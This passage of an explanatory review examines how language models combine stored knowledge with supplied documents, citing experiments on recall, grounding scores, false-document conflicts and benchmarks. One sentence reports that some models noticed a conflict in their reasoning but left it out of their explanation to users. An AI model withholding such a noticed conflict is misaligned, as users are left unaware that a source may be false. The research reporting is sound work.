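They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears and had it either continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked where Oasis first played, in different words, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model answered each question eight times, and *g*(*q*) is the share of its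 gradable answers to question *q* that were correct. If *E* is the set of two encoding tests and *Q* the set of four recall questions, then

$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q,\; g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it passes either encoding test, but knows the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without step-by-step reasoning, so that the model could not work the fact out, but tested recall both with and without such reasoning.

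The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with at most 20% of those it had not encoded. So reasoning can make a model's parametric statements more accurate, though it also tends to lower the model's CK score.

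The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each test would pass at least one of two encoding tests 99% of the time, but would answer all four recall questions correctly only 66% of the time, even though the tests are equally difficult. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller in practice.

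Other comparisons suggest that part of the gap is real. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, only 5 points less than the 99.5% for popular pages. Direct recall of the encoded facts was 21 points lower (63.3% against 84.6%). The same definitions applied to both groups, so they can't easily explain why recall fell so much more than encoding. GPT-5 also recalled fewer facts when questions were reversed (74% against 82.9%), but reversed questions were no harder for most models when they could choose from a list of answers.

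A wrong parametric statement may look invented even when the model has stored the right answer. Scaling mainly helps with storage. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, but the larger model couldn't recall many of the newly stored facts.

### Tracing statements to the training data

A more direct approach is to look at what the model trained on. This requires a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, sorted its answers by whether the training data covered the question and whether the answer was correct:

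| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data | Robust memorization | Knowledge attrition |
| Not in the training data | Systematic generalization | Epistemic void |

For facts, they wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in the training data and compared them with questions about events after the model's release. For mathematics, they compared school problems the model had trained on with new problems from the same collection. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

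| Questions | Seen in training | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 80% to 83% | 44% |
| School mathematics | 90% | 88% |

Exposure made a large difference for facts but very little for mathematics, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen. This supports distinguishing memorised facts from new inferences.

However, the measured gap for facts is probably too large. To remove questions the models might have answered from older material, Ye and colleagues discarded any question that one of three OLMo models had answered correctly even once in 11 attempts. This also removes questions that a model could answer by generalising or guessing correctly. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the bias and report that a gap remains without the filter, though its size varies. They also identified exposure by matching exact strings, which misses paraphrases.

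They claim that models encode rare facts but fail to express them. For names that occur only once in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of questions correctly, while a probe on its hidden states scored 84%. But the probe's task was to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which it could do by detecting uncertainty, even if the model had never stored the right answer. Calderon and colleagues' tests are better evidence for this claim because they require the model to produce the fact.

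*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces individual phrases instead. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for word-for-word matches with an answer, keeps the longest matches with the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer because the index is sorted in advance, like a dictionary. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the system found the same words in the training data. It also found a step of OLMo's solution to a competition mathematics problem there, so text that looks like a new inference may be partly copied.

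A match does not show that the model learned the statement from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause or as supporting evidence. *TRAK* (2023) poses the harder problem of finding the training examples that caused a model to state a fact. This is again the difference between corroborative and contributive attribution.

Finding no match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. Decisions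 are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so the 1% figure doesn't show that the model reached them independently of its training text.

### Facts that support new inferences

A model can recall some facts without being able to generalise from them in a given task. Mehri and Schütze call these facts inert, and call facts that support further generalisation active.

One experiment assigned an arbitrary animal to each continent, for instance the crab to Europe and the zebra to Asia, without telling the model the rule. The model was then trained on examples from an imaginary novel in which Paris has the crab as its emblem, and tested on places left out of the training, such as Munich. A model can choose the crab for Munich only by using what it already learned about where Paris and Munich are.

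They repeated this with 70 kinds of fact and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before the new training, they measured how well a simple probe could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's hidden state for the place. Within each model, the probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with later success on the new facts, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The model's ability to recall the original facts had a weaker correlation with that success, 0.63 to 0.74, and much of this correlation arose because easily recalled facts also tended to be easy for the probe to read.

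This is a correlation, since Mehri and Schütze did not test whether changing how readable a fact was had any effect. It also concerns what models learn from further training, not what they infer while answering a question. But it is a reason not to assume that a model that can state the warfarin interaction when asked will also apply it to a patient's record.

### One class or several

Defenders of the single class can argue that a definition based on outputs should not sort statements by origin, because an output does not reveal its origin. The tracing studies support them. Ye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues needed the full training data, which is not public for models such as GPT-4o. Calderon and colleagues needed to know the right answer in advance and to ask about each fact dozens of times. None of this is possible for someone with one answer from a closed model. Readers also have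 a reason to group parametric statements together, since the supplied documents are not enough to confirm any of them.

Critics can reply that the problems in this class need different remedies. If the model recalled a fact wrongly, letting it reason may help, and Calderon and colleagues' recovery rates are the best evidence that the benefit depends on whether the model stored the fact. If it never stored the fact, someone has to supply a document or train the model further. The bleeding warning needs only a source for its medical premise, while the invented stomach bleed should come out of the summary. A hospital that judged its system by the PK score alone would count removing the warning as the same improvement as removing the invented bleed.

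The critics have the better case, because some of these divisions don't require any claim about origins. Ding and colleagues' annotators separated true additions from fabrications and contradictions using only the document, the summary and a web search. Checking whether outside sources support a statement without the record would also separate the bleeding warning from the general fact about warfarin, because those sources support the general fact but can't support a claim about this woman. This would still not show whether the model worked out her risk from the two drugs or repeated a familiar warning, but a doctor would know which premise to look up.

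## How much of an answer comes from outside the context

Two well-known results seem to contradict each other. Tao and colleagues (2024) found that about 30% of the statements in models' long answers went beyond the context. Yet in a conflict experiment by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, models followed a document that contradicted their own answer about 96% of the time. The 96% figure comes from a later comparison by Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*.

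The two percentages count different things. Suppose that in a long answer the context entails *r* statements, contradicts *x* statements, and neither entails nor contradicts another *a*, which are additions. Then

$$\mathrm{CK} = \frac{r}{r + x + a} \times 100$$

A conflict experiment asks about one disputed fact at a time. If *d* short answers give the document's version and *m* give the remembered one, the model follows the context at a rate of

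$$\frac{d}{d + m}$$

Additions don't appear in this second formula. An answer about the Boeing 717 with 14 statements from the document and 6 compatible additions has a CK score of 70, although it never contradicts the document. If the document falsely gave the aircraft three engines, the same model might still answer "three" every time.

### Shares in long answers

For the 2024 study, Tao and colleagues built a dataset called WikiAtomic from 200 Wikipedia articles, with 50 atomic statements from each. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these statements and the request "With this information, tell me about [topic]". The table shows the percentage of statements in the answers that the context entailed.

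| Model | 10 statements in context | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48 | 67 | 73 | 72 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | 64 | 68 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69 | 75 | 75 | 72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73 | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62 | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 58 | 65 | 66 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 61 | 66 | 69 |
| Phi-3 | 24 | 37 | 42 | 49 |
| Average | 56 | 64 | 67 | 67 |

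The 30% figure applies to longer contexts. With ten statements in the context, 44% of the average answer came from outside it. For Phi-3, a very small model, the share was still about half with 50 statements.

Models wrote the most when they had no document. A few statements of context removed most of the outside material, but no model stopped adding it. The additions were similar from one context length to the next, so each model seems to reuse a small set of facts about a topic.

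The 30% is how much models add when the request does not forbid outside material. In a test on 20 topics, Tao and colleagues told the models to use only the context, and the outside material almost disappeared.

In 2025, Tao and colleagues gave six models 100 topics in each of three languages. In English, most CK scores levelled off between 70 and 75, but OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3 235B reached only about 55. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Scores were generally lower in Danish, which makes up less of the text that models train on.

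All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

A CK score is the share of an answer that comes from the context, so it does not measure how much of the context the answer uses. An answer that repeats two of 50 statements from the context and adds nothing scores 100, even though it leaves out 96% of the context. The 70% therefore does not support Tao and colleagues' further claim that models do not make full use of the context.

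### Which parts of the context models leave out

Recall has to be measured separately. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o drew about equally on all parts of a context with fewer than ten statements, but from about 25 statements on, it increasingly favoured the first quarter. The 2025 study found the same preference, which it called "lost-in-the-later", in all six models and all three languages.

Encyclopedia articles put the most important facts first, which could explain why answers favour the opening, so Tao and colleagues shuffled the statements for 450 questions. The pattern of recall shifted by only about 5%, which suggests that position matters more than importance. They suspect that models learn to favour early text during training. A simpler explanation is that the answers mostly follow the order of the context, so a model that stops at its usual length will leave out the end. Rahimi and colleagues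 found that summaries draw on all positions, which is another reason not to assume a general weakness with later text.

Statements from outside the context, like the 117 passengers in GPT-4o's answer about the Boeing 717, become more common towards the end of an answer. The rise is steepest when the context has only 10 or 20 statements, as would be expected if models use the document first and then add other facts. But with 50 statements, models still added outside facts while leaving much of the document unused, so they add them not only when they have used up the document.

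### Why reasoning models score lower

Tao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models score lower because their long, step-by-step answers drift from the document. The CK score can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish an irrelevant digression from a sound inference that needs one outside premise, such as the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen.

Differences in answer length could also explain the gap. Suppose two models each repeat 14 statements from a document. If one adds 6 statements and the other adds 12, the first scores 70 (14/20) and the second about 54 (14/26), even though both used the document equally. In the 2025 study, the reasoning models had a limit of 2,048 tokens, twice that of the other models, so they may have had more room for additions.

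Another result from the same paper fits this explanation. Tao and colleagues told Llama 3.2 90B, which is not a reasoning model, to think through the context step by step before answering. Its answers were often less than half as long as usual and recalled less of the context, yet the CK score in English rose from about 70 to at least 73. These scores contradict the paper's list of findings, where Tao and colleagues write that step-by-step prompting gives the lowest CK use.

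To find out whether reasoning models drift from the document or draw inferences from it, someone would have to count the statements in their answers and sort the unsupported ones by hand. Until then, a score of 55 means that a reader has more to check, but it doesn't establish that the model relied too little on the document.

### Long answers from false documents

In the 2025 study, Tao and colleagues also tested false contexts for 20 topics by swapping the names of people and places throughout a 20-statement context. Each cell below gives the CK score with the true context, then with the false one.

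| Model | English | Danish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 → 69 | 68 → 53 | 49 → 59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76 → 65 | 73 → 49 | 72 → 52 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76 → 67 | 71 → 62 | 69 → 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73 → 68 | 62 → 53 | 67 → 64 |
| o3 | 50 → 46 | 49 → 42 | 52 → 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 55 → 53 | 56 → 50 | 53 → 50 |

The score fell in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception was GPT-4o in Spanish. Its score of 49 with true contexts is so far below its other scores that it may be an error or due to chance in a small sample.

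In English, CK scores fell only modestly, so the models mostly repeated what the false documents contained. The remaining cases are less clear, because a model lowers its CK score whether it corrects a false statement or leaves it out and writes something else. There may also be more corrections than the scores reflect, since entailment classifiers often miss changed details.

In English, every model scored higher when the true half of a mixed context came first than when the false half came first. This fits the preference for early text, but most of the differences are under five points.

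### Short answers about disputed facts

Xie and colleagues designed their experiment to make false documents convincing. They first asked a model a question without a document, such as "Who is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind?", and recorded its answer (Demis Hassabis) and its explanation. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer, such as Jeff Dean. If the model changed its original answer after reading its own explanation, the researchers dropped the question, because the model's memory was not firm. Otherwise, the model read the false passage and had to choose one of the two names or "uncertain", so it could not add anything else to its answer.

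The models were highly receptive to these passages, but often answered from memory when Xie and colleagues used the cruder method of Longpre and colleagues, which only swaps names. One altered passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." because the mention of the monument made the substitution obvious. Models also tended to favor the answer in their memory when they were given evidence for both answers.

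The share of answers that kept to memory was 47% for Longpre and colleagues and at most 4% for Xie and colleagues, a gap of about 43 points. Jeripity Venkata puts the gap at 49 points by comparing the 47% with the 96% for Xie and colleagues, but those two figures measure different things. The 43-point gap is still large, and the quality of the passages probably explains part of it.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Replacing the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often, by 1 to 57 points, with a median of 19.

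### Experiments on more recent models

Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 facts, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. The facts were divided into three equal groups by how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia page. Each model saw the same false sentence about a fact in several conditions. In one, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the facts, there was a further condition in which the model was told to rely on its own knowledge and not the document. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

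| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts | Sentence alone, well-known facts | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
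| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. The same model can give the false answer in nearly all cases or in fewer than one in ten, depending on the instruction. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had other answers available, but by default they gave the document's.

Part of this deference is unsurprising because the models had no correct memory of many of the facts. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. In a related condition, Llama followed the false sentence for 83% of the facts it had got wrong on its own but for only 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed little difference between the two groups of facts.

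Jeripity Venkata concludes that models resist more once they have committed to an answer, but the wording of the prompts could also explain the result. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84% of the time overall when it had answered in a real earlier turn, and 98% when a single message only reminded it of its answer. After the real earlier turn, the next message began with "New source disagrees", which alerted the model to the conflict. The two versions differed in both the earlier turn and this alert, so either could have caused the drop.

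The newest results come from *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that all five could reliably answer. For each question, another model wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. When shown the article, the models mostly adopted its answer, though GPT and Claude kept their own more often than the others. The models did resist the false claims in FaithEval, an older set of conflicts, where they are easier to spot.

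Only about a third of the answers mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model would otherwise say. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in their explanation to the user. When it did the longer writing tasks, GPT-5.4 was the most likely to correct the false claim. The behavioural definition counts such corrections as parametric, so a model that warns users about false claims can have a lower CK score than one that doesn't.

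### What makes a model keep to its memory

How much a model's answer draws on the context depends partly on how familiar the subject is from training. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is shown "Harry hugged Voldemort" and asked how friendly the two are. The model's training text mentioned their rivalry many times, so the hug should change its answer less than "Susie hugged Alia" would for two people unfamiliar to the model.

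To measure this, they compare the model's probabilities for each possible answer with and without the context. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* without the context and *p*(*a* | *c*) its probability with context *c*, the persuasion score of the context is

$$\psi(c) = \sum_a p(a \mid c)\,\log \frac{p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose a model gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Slovenia and Oz a probability of 0.1. After it reads that the capital is Oz, both stand at 0.5. The score is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A context that changes nothing scores 0. The susceptibility of a question about some person or place is the average of this score over many contexts:

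$$\chi = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c)$$

Unlike a conflict rate, these scores also register a true document that makes the model more confident.

Du and colleagues computed them for 122 kinds of fact, using older Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the one model they examined closely, susceptibility was lower for questions about people and places that were common in the training data. Jeripity Venkata's results for well-known facts agree, as do those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that models answered from memory more often on popular subjects. But Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of frequency in only 17 of their 31 models, and none in Qwen3-32B, the largest. A model trained on enough text may store even rarely mentioned capitals so firmly that frequency no longer matters.

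Larger models also tended to rely on memory more often in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, partly because they had learned more. The smaller Pythia models could not name any book's author without help, so they had no remembered answer to rely on when given a false one. Training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. It made the Ministral-3 Instruct models rely on memory more, by 21 points on average, and the Qwen3 models less, by 13.

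The wording of the question mattered far more. Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital in 0% of cases with the question-and-answer prompt about Poland, but in 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead. That phrase suggests that common knowledge should follow. These were raw text prompts without the usual chat format, so the same models may behave differently in a product. Still, the difference is so large that it is hard to say how much a model relies on its context without specifying the prompt.

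Longer contexts can also make a model rely more or less on its memory, depending on what fills them. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid a passage in up to about 120,000 tokens of irrelevant text. As the text grew longer, two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, more often gave their remembered answer when the passage contradicted it. Llama's accuracy was up to 10 points lower on passages that contradicted its memory than on passages that agreed with it. In WikiAtomic, longer contexts had the opposite effect, because every added statement was about the topic and gave the model more to repeat.

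### Questions that need both sources

In long answers, models add unrequested facts from outside the context, yet they often fail to supply such facts when a question requires them.

Cheng and colleagues tested this with EchoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that they gave to six models from 2024. In one example, the model is told in the context that Z-man was born on Earth and is asked for the shape of the planet where he was born. To answer, it has to supply the fact that the Earth is round. Cheng and colleagues had already checked that each model knew the missing fact, and they told it to combine the context with its own knowledge. The table shows how often three of the models chose "unknown" on questions about biology.

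| Information supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 36% | 66% |
| The context's half only | 63% | 60% | 46% |
| Both halves | 0.1% | 8% | 21% |

Llama and GPT-4o were more likely to answer "unknown" when given a relevant document than when given none. Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama had answered correctly on its own but failed with the extra information. In 93.5% of these cases, Llama relied on the context and the answer options, and even responded that it had too little information. They suspect that training is responsible, because it mostly has models answer either from a document or from memory.

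The question format may explain why the same kind of model adds facts freely elsewhere. A "Tell me about" prompt calls for more material, whereas a multiple-choice question with an "unknown" option makes it easy for the model not to answer. In the part of EchoQA where the context conflicts with the model's memory, few models apart from o1 answered from memory in more than 10% of cases.

Fu and colleagues built a similar test for long documents. One question asks for the favourite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*. The model has to recall that this was Albert Camus, then find the sentence in the document about Camus's favourite thing. Qwen2.5 models improved steadily with size, but Llama 3.1 improved little between 8 and 70 billion parameters. A technique that helped models find information in long texts also made them worse at recalling facts when the text was irrelevant.

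### Memory can help without adding statements

A model's memory can affect its answer even if every statement in the answer comes from the document. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They also made ten fictitious versions of every article, replacing names, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the structure and logic. A model that relied only on the text should have done equally well on the real and fictitious versions.

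All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which nearly doubled its error rate. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on questions that required inference. GPT-OSS-20B dropped 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort, so more reasoning didn't close the gap.

When models failed a reasoning question about a fictitious article, they gave the real article's answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, which does not support the explanation that they recall the real answer instead of reading. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to work with, although Tighidet and colleagues did not identify how. For the three models whose curves the paper presents in detail, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose to about half, then partly recovered as the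 share rose further. A half-altered article mixes real and invented facts about the same subject, so the model has to handle conflicts as well as unfamiliar names.

A correct answer about the real Apollo programme can be fully grounded in the context and still depend partly on the model's parametric knowledge. Neither a CK score nor a conflict test would detect this dependence.

### Choosing a measurement

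| What someone wants to know | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| How much of a long answer needs support from elsewhere | CK score, together with the number of statements |
| Whether the model will adopt a correction in a document | Conflict test with fluent text and the system's usual prompt |
| Whether the model can apply what it knows to a new document | Questions that need both sources, as in EchoQA |
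| Whether the model reads unfamiliar material as well as familiar material | Matched real and fictitious documents |

A conflict test does not count material that a model adds, so a hospital should not use a 96% rate from such a test to estimate how much of a summary its doctors must check.

One experiment could connect the first two measurements. Researchers would take a 20-statement document and test which of its facts a current model can already state without it. They would alter five of those facts in fluent prose, then ask the model to write about the topic and, in separate conversations, ask about each altered fact directly. Human judges would sort the statements in the long answer into those from the document, corrections, compatible additions, and inferences that need both the document and parametric knowledge. The researchers would repeat the procedure with the original document,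 with contexts of other lengths, and with differently worded requests.

This would give *r*, *x*, *a*, *d* and *m* for the same model and the same facts. If the model repeated all five false facts in both formats and added several true ones of its own, it would have a low CK score despite deferring completely to the document. If it accepted the false facts in short answers but corrected them in long ones, the source it follows would depend on the format of the question.

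## Why a grounded answer need not be correct

A grounded statement is only as reliable as the document that supports it. Suppose a document about the Boeing 717 correctly states that the aircraft has two engines but, because of a typing error, gives the number built as 165 instead of 156. A model's answer could then contain all four combinations of grounded or not and correct or not:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
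|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The 717 has two engines | Boeing built 165 of them |
| Not grounded | Production ended in 2006 | It can carry at most 117 passengers |

A reader who has only the document can tell which statements it supports, but not which are correct. The document does not mention when production ended or the passenger capacity. The date given is right and the capacity is wrong, but both look equally plausible, so the reader needs another source to tell which is correct. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, lists "correct but unsupported" answers among the failures of RAG systems.

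The typing error is harder to catch because a reader who checks the figure of 165 will find it in the document and may trust it more.

### CK scores and agreement with Wikipedia

In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested whether grounded answers tend to be correct. They used a modified version of FActScore, a method that splits an answer into small facts and measures how many of them an external source supports. They grouped the answers by CK score and compared the average FActScore of each group.

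Answers with higher CK scores had higher FActScores in all three languages. The larger models had high FActScores across the range of CK scores. Smaller models and reasoning models had lower FActScores when CK scores were low, but their FActScores rose faster as CK scores increased. In the highest range of CK scores, all the models had similar FActScores. Tao and colleagues conclude that more grounding is "a universally effective way to mitigate hallucination".

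This result was likely from the start, because the contexts were Wikipedia sentences and FActScore also checked the answers against Wikipedia. Wikipedia almost certainly supports any statement the context entails, whether or not the statement is true. A model that repeated a mistake from a Wikipedia article would get credit on both measures.

A better test would use false contexts. Tao and colleagues had already made some for 20 topics, and the models mostly repeated them. For those answers, FActScores should fall as CK scores rise. Tao and colleagues also warn in the paper's limitations that "better grounding does not always mean better factuality".

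The same problem affects their experiment on summaries. They told Llama 3.2 90B to use only the supplied material and to draw on all of it evenly. The average CK score rose from 83 to 91 for meeting transcripts and from 77 to 83 for collections of tweets. They describe this as reducing the risk of hallucination, but they compared the summaries only with the source material and with summaries written by people. A summary that accurately reflects a collection of tweets can still repeat their errors.

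### When more grounding improves accuracy

Let *g* be the share of an answer's statements that are grounded, *p* the accuracy of those statements and *q* the accuracy of the rest. The accuracy of the whole answer is

$$A = gp + (1 - g)q$$

Suppose that 95% of grounded statements and 80% of the others are correct. If 70% of the answer is grounded, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905. Raising the grounded share to 90% increases the accuracy to 0.935. But if the context is poor and only 60% of grounded statements are correct, the same change lowers the accuracy:

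| Accuracy of grounded statements | 70% grounded | 90% grounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The change in accuracy equals the change in *g* multiplied by *p* − *q*. More grounding therefore improves accuracy only if the context is more reliable than what the model adds.

The formula also explains why the models' FActScores converged. When Wikipedia is both the context and the source used to check facts, *p* is close to 1 for every model, so the models differ mainly in *q*. Suppose *q* is 0.5 for a small model and 0.9 for a large one. If half of each answer is grounded, their scores are 0.75 and 0.95. If 90% is grounded, they are 0.95 and 0.99. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04 because less of each answer comes from the model's own knowledge, and it would shrink even if grounding had no effect on the quality of that knowledge.

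These calculations assume that *p* and *q* stay fixed as *g* changes, but in practice they may change. A model that has to add less may leave out its least certain additions first, which would raise *q*. A false document can also lower *q*. If a model calculates a yearly average from the figure of 165 aircraft and production dates learned in training, it adds an error that the document does not entail.

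Accuracy also doesn't measure how much useful information an answer loses when ungrounded statements are deleted. Suppose an answer has 70 grounded statements and 30 ungrounded ones. Raising the grounded share to 90% by deleting ungrounded statements means removing about 22 of them. If 80% of those are correct, the reader loses about 18 true statements along with 4 false ones.

### True additions in summaries

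Before chatbots were common, summarisation researchers had to decide how to treat true information that a summary adds to its source. Maynez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field had no consensus on whether a summary could contain such additions. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that many of them help the reader. In their example, a news article refers only to "Mr Juncker", while the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and a reader who has never heard of Juncker needs them.

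To find out how common such additions were, they labelled every name, place, date and number in 800 summaries by BART, the text generator that Lewis and colleagues had also used.

| Relation to the article and the world | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The article supports it | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| The article does not support it, but it is true | 441 | 15.5% |
| The article does not support it, and it is false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
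| It misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the additions (441 of 862) were true. The real share may be higher, because the annotators counted an addition as false if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of additions were erroneous, but they studied other systems and marked whole stretches of text. Cao and colleagues point out that the earlier annotators often marked an entire summary if it missed the point of the article.

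With additions like BART's, a rule against all ungrounded details would remove about as many true ones as false ones. Cao and colleagues therefore built a classifier to separate them. It used the probability of each name with and without the article, much as Abbas and colleagues later did to detect claims from memory. Cao and colleagues reasoned that an article about European asylum policy should make "Jean-Claude" more likely even if it never mentions the first name, but should do little to raise the probability of a false detail. The classifier also used whether the name appeared in the article.

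The classifier was barely better than simple word matching at judging whether a detail was grounded (93.1% against 92.9%), but it was much better at judging whether a detail was true (right 91.0% of the time against 81.3%). Word matching was no use for judging truth, since calling every detail true would have been right about 85% of the time. The document is enough to judge whether a detail is grounded, but judging whether it is true takes knowledge from elsewhere.

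Cao and colleagues then trained a summariser, penalising it only for details that the classifier labelled false. They report that its summaries became more accurate without copying more of the article's wording.

### Benchmarks that grade grounding and recall separately

Some current benchmarks measure only recall or only faithfulness to a supplied text. SimpleQA Verified, by Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), tests recall with 1,000 short questions and no documents. It is a cleaned-up version of an OpenAI test that contained wrong answers and repeated questions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes leaderboards that measure whether models add details that the text they are given doesn't support.

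*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which tests both abilities in the same models. In its grounding test, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether every claim in the answer is grounded, and the score is the average of their pass rates.

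The judges also fail answers that do not address the request. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This is grounded and presumably true, but it does not tell the user what the challenges were.

In the recall test, the model answers 2,104 short questions without documents or search. One question is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models have probably seen them in training. To make the test hard, the team kept only questions that five open models had all answered wrongly.

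The table shows the scores of nine of the 15 models that the team tested in late 2025, with their ranks among all 15.

| Model | Grounding | Rank | Recall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 1 | 63.2% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 2 | 30.7% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 3 | 55.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 4 | 76.4% | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 5 | 30.6% | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 7 | 16.0% | 14 |
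| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 10 | 58.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 12 | 51.5% | 6 |
| o3 | 36.2% | 14 | 57.1% | 4 |

The 15 models rank differently on the two tests, with a rank correlation of only about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. OpenAI's o3 is near the top for recall and near the bottom for grounding, which fits its low CK scores in Tao and colleagues' experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores nearly as high as Pro on grounding but less than half as high on recall.

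Grounding and recall also have different leaders in more recent scores. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first for grounding, with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first for recall, with 78.9%. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the leaders may have changed again.

An overall score can hide these differences. The FACTS suite averages scores for grounding, recall, image questions and web search. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same average (50.5 and 50.4), although Flash scores 24 points higher on grounding and GPT-4.1 scores 21 points higher on recall. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn little from the average.

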